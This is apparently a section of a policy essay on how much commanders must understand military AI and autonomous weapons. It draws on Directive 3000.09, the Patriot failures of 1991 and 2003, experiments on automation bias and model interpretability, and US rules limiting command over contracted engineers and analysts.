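Understanding most systems that learn from data is not the same as understanding their code. An officer who had memorised the code of the toy palm-tree classifier would not have foreseen its original error or the error that retraining introduced.

Someone still has to read the code, for instance to find out when a monitor intervenes. The argument for "yes" therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the commander needs someone she can rely on to understand the code and tell her what matters in it.

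### Mechanics, lawyers and software engineers

The main argument that control does not require understanding the code is that commanders already rely on experts whose work they could not do themselves. A squadron commander sends up aircraft whose engines she could not repair, and takes legal advice from an officer whose research she could not reproduce. Nobody concludes that she has lost control of her squadron. On this argument, a classifier should be no different.

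She has good reasons to trust the mechanic, though. He has inspected this engine against a written standard and signed for the work. If she grounds the aircraft, he has to obey. She may also recognise some signs of engine trouble herself. She does not always have the same reasons to trust software engineers.

An engine is normally unchanged a few hours after it passes inspection, but software may not be. Mako points out that frequent over-the-air updates make it hard to keep auditable records current. A faulty update can also reach a whole fleet overnight, whereas a mechanic who fits a bad part endangers one aircraft at a time. Defenders of the analogy can reply that mechanics alter engines too, and that air forces handle this by inspecting them again. American policy similarly requires tests of later changes to weapons software, and a new senior review if changes to an autonomous weapon's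 algorithms or intended targets take it outside the original approval. This answers the objection as long as somebody tells the commander that the software has changed.

Many faults in learned software also show up only in particular surroundings. A turbine blade stays cracked wherever a mechanic inspects it, but Maven's palm-tree error could not appear in a place without palm trees. In this respect an engineer is more like a lawyer than a mechanic, because legal advice also depends on the situation. A lawyer who has not heard about the school beside the target can reason correctly and still give bad advice. Commanders deal with this by including lawyers in the planning. They could do the same with an engineer, provided she has the security clearance to hear the plan and they can reach her when it changes.

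The engineer may also work for a company, which leaves her outside the commander's authority, though armed forces have long relied on civilian contractors to maintain equipment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against an engineer secretly changing a system, but it does not ensure that a fault is repaired before a mission. Approval also comes from the federal government, so an officer in the field could be among the last to hear about a change.

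Finally, the commander may be unable to get a second opinion. If she doubts her lawyer's advice, she can ask the lawyer at the next headquarters. But many commercial autonomy systems use proprietary algorithms, which, as Mako notes, limit how thoroughly government reviewers can examine the systems. If only the seller can explain a classifier, she has to rely on the seller's explanation.

This doesn't mean that the commander should learn to program. Reading code fluently would help her little without access to the code, notice of updates or authority over the people who make them. But the argument from mechanics and lawyers works only for a commander who can reach an engineer whose work somebody else can check, and only some units have such an engineer.

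### The law and commanders' knowledge

The law on precautions in attack does not mention software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but, as Miller notes, supports many of its provisions.

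These duties imply some knowledge of any AI system used in an attack. An officer cannot verify a target from a label on a screen unless she has some idea how often such labels are wrong. She cannot choose the less harmful of two weapons without comparing their errors. To call off an attack, she needs to know how to stop the system and how late she can do so. The word "feasible" also makes the duty depend on circumstances. Asking a company representative in the next room whether the model was trained on images of ambulances is arguably feasible when there is time, but it may not be five minutes before an incoming missile lands.

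Miller proposes turning duties like these into design requirements for autonomous weapons. A commander must be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, explain them to her forces, and limit at least the time and area in which it operates. When the weapon does something unexpected, the force must be able to investigate why. If enemy jamming is likely, the commander may also need to set in advance whether the weapon keeps attacking when it loses contact.

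Knowledge of a system's inner workings becomes relevant again when an error has to be investigated. Miller expects this work to fall to a high level of command with access to specialists. He also thinks lawful use requires "understandable AI", which lets people review the basis for a system's actions. Without it, he argues, commanders would probably have to severely restrict an autonomous weapon after an unexplained error, or stop using it. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out many current models, because engineers can trace the causes of only some of their outputs. Under a less demanding version, it might be enough for investigators to recreate the scene, run the same model on it many times and find out which conditions produce the error.

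Miller also says that an unintended action is truly unforeseeable only the first time it happens. This is too optimistic for software that changes, because each update can introduce an error that no earlier accident pointed to. Whether the commander should have known about the error is then a question for criminal law.

### Directive 3000.09 and other policies

American policy divides the necessary knowledge among several people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, sets out these expectations:

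| Person | What the directive provides for |
|---|---|
| Operator | Certified training, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Commander in the field | Training and doctrine that ensure she understands the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including enemy interference |
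| "Relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources that they can audit and explain |
| Head of a combatant command | Use of the system only in ways consistent with its design, testing, certification and approval |

The directive makes the armed services and Special Operations Command mainly responsible for ensuring that commanders understand these systems, and requires them to write the training and review it periodically. If a commander has never learned that a classifier fails in fog, her service may therefore be as much at fault as she is. The provision on "relevant personnel" comes closest to requiring technical understanding, but it does not define that term, so an engineer or tester could meet the requirement on the commander's behalf.

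The policy also requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator.

The directive's general requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", has no formal or agreed definition. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service (2026) interprets it as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of the weapon. A commander could meet that standard by assessing an area and sending in a weapon that then operates autonomously, as long as she knew enough to make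 the assessment.

Other policy texts use similar language. Under the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, states should train people who use military AI systems or approve their use. The training should help them understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it, and protect them against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In Britain, JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts the department's AI principles into practice. One principle requires that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so.

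None of these texts specifies how much understanding is enough. A service could meet the "capabilities and limitations" requirement with a two-hour briefing or a month in a simulator. A more useful test would be whether the commander can name, before a mission, the conditions under which she would switch the system off.

Decision-support software falls outside Directive 3000.09, but a House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate draft with its own rules for autonomous weapons and military AI faced an uncertain path through Congress, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

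### The overdue update and the Geneva conference

The memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it annually after that. As far as public sources show, no new version had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Meanwhile, it wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November lists deadlines for guidance to the forces, new career fields in robotics and the choice of a commander, but she reports none for updating the directive.

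The White House memorandum is mixed evidence of what a new text might require of commanders. Its definition of controllability does not mention what anyone must understand beforehand, but the memorandum orders a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations.

International rules are further off. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. To prepare for it, a group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to use the report's "elements for an instrument" as the basis for a binding protocol within a year.

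The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus. Russia drew out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according to Guardian reporting summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

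The conference therefore created no new legal duty for commanders to know anything specific about autonomous weapons. The Red Cross committee regretted the outcome and urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, using a weapon would be lawful only if someone could predict what it would do. States would then have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be and who has to demonstrate this, which could be a company's testers rather than the officer who deploys the weapon.

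## What accidents and experiments show about knowledge and control

Two failures of the Patriot air-defence system help show how much a commander needs to know about an automated weapon, because in both cases someone working for the Army already knew of the kind of weakness involved. Researchers have also tested whether people who know more about AI, or who can see how a model works, are better at spotting its mistakes.

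### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery that protected the Dhahran air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

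Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected a battery to run for a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place and defended against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour.

When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and set a window, the "range gate", around that spot. It then ignored everything outside the window. If the object appeared inside, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, and the computer's time was slightly wrong:

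1. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. After 100 hours it had counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 of them.
2. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, so it needed the value of one tenth. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals (0.333...), and the computer had room for only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures fit a stored value of about 0.09999990463, which is too small by 0.00000009537.
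3. Over 3,600,000 tenths, that adds up to 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds.
4. At 2,000 metres per second, a missile covers 0.3433 × 2,000 = 687 metres in that time, so the window was 687 metres out of place.

The first three columns of this table come from GAO. The last column scales up an Israeli measurement of a 20 per cent shift in the window after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift of the window (per cent) |
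|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. The shifts in metres are calculated for a somewhat faster missile than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives elsewhere. At that lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, so at either speed the battery searched more than half a kilometre from the Scud.

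### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Huntsville, Alabama, that maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy and released a corrected version of the software on 16 February.

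On 21 February the office sent a message warning Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window and promising a software change, but it did not specify what counted as "very long". Officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

By 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew had last started it around the day of the warning, if not earlier. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials said arranging air and ground transport in wartime had caused the delay.

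### The code or a time limit

A crew member who understood the code might have helped. A programmer who read the time conversion code and knew that a tenth has no exact binary form could have found the error before the war. She would also have had to realise that the error mattered. The designers expected a battery to move every few hours, and in one that did, the window never shifted far enough to lose a target.

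But the crew needed only one instruction, to restart the system at least every eight hours. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Twelve restarts in 100 hours would have put the battery out of action for 18 minutes at most. Installing new software meant shutting the system down for at least an hour or two.

Calculating this limit did not require the code either. A shift of 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 per cent an hour, which reaches 50 per cent after 20 hours. The project office had the Israeli data for ten days before it sent its warning, but did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop working. An officer who read the warning could have asked how long "very long" was, but GAO does not report whether anyone did.

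American commanders had also passed up a chance to find the fault themselves. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and the commanders decided against portable ones because they believed the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used portable recorders, which is how the U.S. Army learned of the problem.

A restarted battery could have fired at the Scud, but it might still have missed. The Patriot project manager claimed that the system had succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main documents behind the claim did not support it.

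Dhahran is also an unusually easy case for replacing knowledge of the code with a stated limit, because the error grew linearly with running time, which anyone could measure with a watch. A crew could not use a single number to predict the failures of an image classifier that fails only in certain combinations of weather and camouflage.

### The shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that the two accidents killed three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, and the Army asked his laboratory to study what had gone wrong.

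In Patriot's automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. The Army adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and the system is much more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it issued guidance against using automatic mode.

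That changed in 1991, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to handle each step of an engagement. The Army left the Gulf War very pleased with Patriot and, by Hawley's account, came to trust the automatic mode too much. It then reduced crews' training and level of experience.

In the first accident of 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they fired. Commanders then wanted another check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers to be put on standby. The system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

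The second accident happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F-18.

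| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | An operator must authorise the launch |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires unless someone stops it |

### What a commander could have known in 2003

The tactical director needed to know the contents of the bottom right-hand box and which mode his batteries were in to foresee what his order would do. He did not need to read any code. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. If he didn't know, a better briefing would have helped. If he forgot, a prominent display of the mode might have helped more than any amount of prior knowledge, as might an order that could not be mistaken for permission to fire.

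An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes the recommendation to hindsight. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

Commanders could have known that Patriot sometimes misidentified objects, though they could not easily have predicted that interference would create a false missile on that day. Crews had told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and similar incidents had occurred in later operational tests. By his own account, Hawley had also described the general dangers of automation in a 1992 paper, and an investigator told him after the accidents that the paper had predicted everything. The paper was still unpublished in 2003, so an officer in the field could hardly have read it. Hawley also concedes that specialists like him can predict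 the kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but not when or how often.

The Army's training made it harder for crews to use the available knowledge. It taught them to trust the system without question, and the board of inquiry complained that it emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew that has practised only the drill has no reason to doubt a track on the screen. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's identifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not much longer than before and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

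Hawley argues that a list of limits is not enough, and that to intervene properly operators often need deep knowledge of how a system works and how its control algorithms determine what it does. In the terms used earlier, this means understanding the function as well as the operation. The crew at Dhahran needed less, because a crew can follow a restart schedule without understanding the reason for it. An operator who has seconds to decide whether a track is false needs some idea of what produces false tracks.

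Even well-informed operators lose concentration. The general whose request led to Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that anyone, however well trained, can reliably supervise a complex automated system in these conditions. This part of his evidence applies most directly to today's weapons, because people get bored watching a screen where nothing happens, whether the software follows written rules or has learned from data.

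### Automation bias and its opposite

The Patriot crews' misplaced trust in their system was a case of automation bias. People with this bias may act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A commander who responded to the Patriot accidents by teaching her crew to distrust every automated system could cause this problem instead.

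Highly accurate automation can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. So officers can't assume that a more accurate classifier will make their analysts better at catching its remaining errors.

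### Does knowing about AI reduce over-reliance?

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they could see only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide.

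After most of these rounds, participants received a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then keep their first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

The researchers also measured each person's background in AI. "Familiarity" meant having heard or read about AI, "knowledge" meant how well the person answered two quiz questions, and "experience" covered programming and using AI applications. The table gives the estimated chance that a person switched answers after advice from the AI.

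| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on it most, while those with none or a lot relied on it less. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If the same pattern holds for officers, a two-hour briefing on AI could make them more likely to accept its advice without making them better at judging it.

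That conclusion needs some caution because some of the AI's advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. More encouragingly, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose with their AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

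The figures for the highest level of knowledge are also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The study measured general familiarity with AI, and someone who knows how neural networks learn may not know that a particular classifier fails in fog.

### West Point cadets and AI advice

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent.

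The cadets' greater knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap. In an analysis that allowed for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, being a cadet had a significant effect on these errors, but AI background did not. Military training may be one reason. West Point may also attract or select more careful people, and students may take a task more seriously when their own course director sends it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

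The comparison also mixes different years and countries. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the average person's understanding of AI probably did not change much between 2022 and 2025. That assumption is doubtful for people under 26, who were among the most likely to start using the new chatbots.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. Civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description did not predict accuracy in this experiment. But the cadets' response would still be right for a commander who receives a real test record.

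The study's finding on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that the cadets' training had not made them more willing to accept good advice. They describe the trials counted as those in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. However, their total of 516 cadet trials is almost exactly what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If so, the 45 per cent probably includes many trials in which cadets kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it.

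Cadets also lack a commander's years of experience with a system that is nearly always right, and misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no deadly consequences. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, and with mid- and late-career officers. Still, the study shows that people preparing for military command can resist bad advice better than a lay sample would suggest, so the civilian error rate is a poor estimate for trained officers.

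### Seeing inside the model

An officer might catch more errors if she could see how the software reached its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this idea with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited online for small payments, who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model.

The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, plus or minus a fixed amount. Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only the price. Other groups had a model with eight features, again with or without the formula. For the flats that mattered most, all the versions gave the same price, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

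One test used a small flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them. Anyone who read the two-feature formula could see that it left out the number of bedrooms. Yet in the first experiment, participants who saw a formula corrected the price of this flat less than those who saw only the price. The second experiment, which used prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

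The participants who saw the simple formula were best at predicting what price the model would give, but they didn't use this understanding to notice that the price was absurd. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat itself. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and among them, those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than the others.

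This suggests that a warning such as "few training images resemble this one" may help an officer more than a display of the model's reasoning. Looking inside the model can still help testers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their unusual flats by reading the formula and working out where it would go wrong, as a good tester would. Their experiments are several years old, and the participants were lay people with no training in how to use the formula. An image classifier also has no formula that fits on a screen, so an officer would see only an approximation of how it works.

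### Who looks first

Unlike in much military work, participants in the aircraft experiments always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst who uses the Maven Smart System sees the software's box and label first, and may never form an independent opinion. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often analysts accept a wrong label.

The flat-price study partly supports this. In its third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. The researchers think that estimating first may have helped people notice the odd flats, but they had also changed other parts of the procedure.

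A commander could apply the idea without knowing anything about the code by having an analyst look at some raw images before the software marks them. The analyst would need more time for each image, so on a busy night the commander might have to accept fewer targets.

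## Contracted engineers and the chain of command

An officer can order her own analysts to look at raw images before the software marks them. Under American rules, an analyst who works for a company is under a contract and outside her command, so the same instruction may have to come from a contracting officer, a government official who might be on another continent. The engineers who repair and adjust the software are also under a contract and outside her command.

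### Who directs the work

The Department of Defense's *Operational Contract Support Outside the United States* (2024) contains the main rules for contractors on operations abroad. Under this instruction, the contract is the only legal basis for the Pentagon's relationship with a company, and only the contracting officer can enter into it for the government. Commanders may not direct a company or its staff to perform the contract. They also cannot attach the company's employees to a unit or use the contract to take operational or tactical control of them, as they could with soldiers on loan from another command.

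The contracting officer usually appoints a representative to deal with the company and the unit. A commander who wants a classifier retrained asks this representative, even if the engineer who would do the work sits at the next desk. The commander can tell the engineer what the unit needs, but the engineer does not have to treat it as an order.

A commander has more power over where a contracted engineer goes and how he behaves. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts, *Contractor Personnel Supporting U.S. Armed Forces Deployed Outside the United States* (2023), requires companies to ensure that their deployed staff comply with the combatant commander's orders, including those on security, health and safety. The combatant commander heads an organisation such as Africa Command, several levels above the officer on the operations floor. Local commanders can keep an engineer out of a base or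 worksite and suspend his security access. If he endangers the mission, the contracting officer can make the company replace him at its own expense.

A commander can therefore stop an engineer more easily than she can make him do something. The head of Africa Command could plausibly forbid anyone to alter targeting software during an attack, as a safety measure that binds contractors too. But only the contracting officer can order a contractor to retrain a model by morning, because that would be an order to perform the contract. The commander's power to stop an engineer also depends on where he works. She can lock the server room, but a developer in Virginia can still send an update over the network, and the clause on deployed staff does not apply to him.

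### Emergencies

An emergency gives the commander only limited extra authority. During an enemy attack or a natural disaster, the combatant commander or a designated officer may urge contractors to take shelter or leave. In armed conflict, commanders can also control the movement of people and vehicles near the fighting. Neither power lets an officer order a contracted engineer to stay and repair a failed server under fire.

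A contract with the deployed-forces clause requires the company to identify staff in mission-essential jobs and keep essential services running. If an evacuation is not mandatory, the company must keep enough people on site to meet its obligations unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. But the clause also requires the company to tell its employees that they may quit at any time. A company that loses its only engineer during a battle may have broken its contract, and it would still have no one on site to repair a failed server.

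The Pentagon's instruction requires commanders to assess this danger, including the risk that contractors will refuse to work, or be unable to, when nobody can replace them in time. If commanders expect an operation to last more than a year or to need over $250 million of contracted support, they must put the assessment in writing, with a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include ways to rely less on contractors for critical work.

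### A change that the contract does not cover

Suppose a contract pays a company to keep a drone-video classifier running and to correct its mistakes with three labels: "person", "truck" and "tank". An officer learns that ambulances will use a road near tonight's target, and she wants the software to label them. The request might go like this:

1. She works out what her own people can do. Analysts can watch the road themselves and ignore the software's labels there, which requires nobody's permission.
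2. She asks the contracting officer's representative whether the contract covers a fourth label. It does not.
3. The engineer offers to add the label as a favour. If he does, her request does not commit the government to pay for the work, or the company to test and maintain it.
4. The contracting officer looks for authority to order the change. The deployed-forces clause allows written orders that change where the company works or what equipment, services and facilities the government supplies. A new label is none of these, so the contracting officer has to use the contract's general provisions on changes or negotiate with the company.
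5. The company collects images of ambulances, retrains the model and tests it.
6. The officer decides whether to use the new version. She should first ask whether it still recognises trucks as well as the old one did.

She will not have the label tonight. A better contract could have saved her the third and fourth steps by paying for an engineer's time and letting the unit set his priorities each week. The representative could then have passed on her request the same day. Under the instruction, the commander who needs an essential service is supposed to help settle the details before the government awards the contract. But that commander may have been her predecessor, or the details may have been settled by a headquarters that did not foresee ambulances. Colonel O'Callaghan's knowledge of army contracting was useful to the 18th Airborne Corps for much the same reason as his knowledge of algorithms.

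### What contractors may not do

American law reserves "inherently governmental functions" for government personnel because they are so closely tied to the public interest. The Pentagon's instruction bars contracts for these functions and requires the official who requests a service to certify in writing that it is not one. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the US military has said it will not let contractors engage in offensive combat or let drone contractors select targets. Contractors may maintain military equipment and support communications, intelligence and surveillance.

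The table applies these rules to four things an engineer or analyst might do.

| Act | May a contractor do it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a server | Yes | The instruction expressly permits maintenance of military equipment |
| Change a target threshold | Sometimes | Whether a military officer chose the new threshold |
| Label an object in a live feed | Usually | Whether someone in uniform reviews the label before acting on it |
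| Press fire | No | Contractors may carry arms only for self-defence, and only with permission |

The threshold is the hardest of the four to classify. Suppose the software marks 40 vehicles as possible targets at a threshold of 80 per cent and 90 vehicles at 60 per cent. An engineer who enters 60 because the commander told him to has carried out her decision. If he chooses 60 himself because the screen looks empty, he has put 50 more vehicles in front of the people who select targets. With an autonomous weapon, he may have added 50 vehicles to those it can attack without human approval. He enters the same number in either case, so a contract that permits him to "adjust settings" does not establish whether he may choose the threshold himself.

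Contractors often do labelling. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) identified ten companies involved in analysing drone video and other imagery for the US military. Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, told the Bureau that he was comfortable with "some contractors sprinkled in" because several people usually watch one target. He was uneasy about contractors telling a commander where the target was, unless the data were clear enough for her to confirm it herself.

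Blanchard's test works well for a video of a truck, but it is harder to apply to a list of targets that software has ranked from dozens of data sources, because the commander cannot confirm the ranking by looking at it. Yilma Makonnen, a graduate student, argues in *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that such rankings give companies influence over military decisions, even when officers decide freely. His argument is mainly conceptual, and he does not show that any particular ranking changed a decision. But it points to a gap in rules based on who selected the target, since an engineer can shape the options without selecting any of them.

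Differences in experience can also make it unclear who is in command. Just Security describes an incident in Najaf in 2004, when an angry crowd gathered around a building that armed security contractors were guarding. A 25-year-old marine corporal, possibly the only uniformed American there, had come to install communications equipment. He seems to have asked the older and more experienced contractors what to do. Accounts differ, and it is unclear who decided to fire. A young officer who asks a company's engineer whether to trust an AI system's detection is in a similar position, although only she has the authority.

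### The contracted analyst at Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that up to 23 people were killed and 12 injured. The death toll is still uncertain, but the U.S. Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of those killed, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

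A Predator drone had been following the vehicles for hours. Its crew was in Nevada, and a team of video analysts, or "screeners", watched the same video in Florida. The primary screener worked for the contractor SAIC. She oversaw six enlisted analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), which drew on a transcript of her sworn interview. She summarized the team's observations minute by minute and sent the summaries by chat to the drone's pilot, who passed them to an Army unit in Afghanistan.

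She reported men of military age with "possible weapons", because the video did not show what they were holding. She also reported children, but later changed that to "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13 years old. At one point she wrote that the vehicles had turned off the road and were no longer heading towards the American troops.

The drone crew believed that the convoy contained insurgents. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike, found that the crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan also failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the convoy was no threat. The Army captain who called in the strike was not in direct contact with the screener, who was surprised to learn of it afterwards.

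The screener's choice of words mattered even though she had not selected a target. Few people would picture a seven-year-old on hearing "adolescent". Another contracted screener at the same base later told the Bureau that "anything you say is going to be interpreted in the most hostile way", and that an observation was hard to take back once he had typed it. An engineer who changes a classifier's labels has a similar influence, but his choice affects every image the model processes.

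US Army Special Operations Command suggested that a civilian contractor might avoid a definite judgement for fear of liability or trouble with the contract. McHale accepted that companies have their own interests, but found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had negatively influenced the strike. The contracted screener's reports were more cautious than the uniformed crew's. Fear of liability could have made her cautious, so the case doesn't rule out the command's theory, but her caution about the weapons was accurate.

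Her status made a clearer difference to discipline. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. He had no such power over an SAIC employee in Florida, although McHale had found no fault with the screeners. McHale was surprised to learn that she was a civilian, and had to ask which company she worked for. The primary screener at Uruzgan had overseen six military personnel. In 2011 another company won the contract for this work at the Florida command, on terms that barred its staff from commanding or supervising military personnel.

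### When an engineer loses protection from attack

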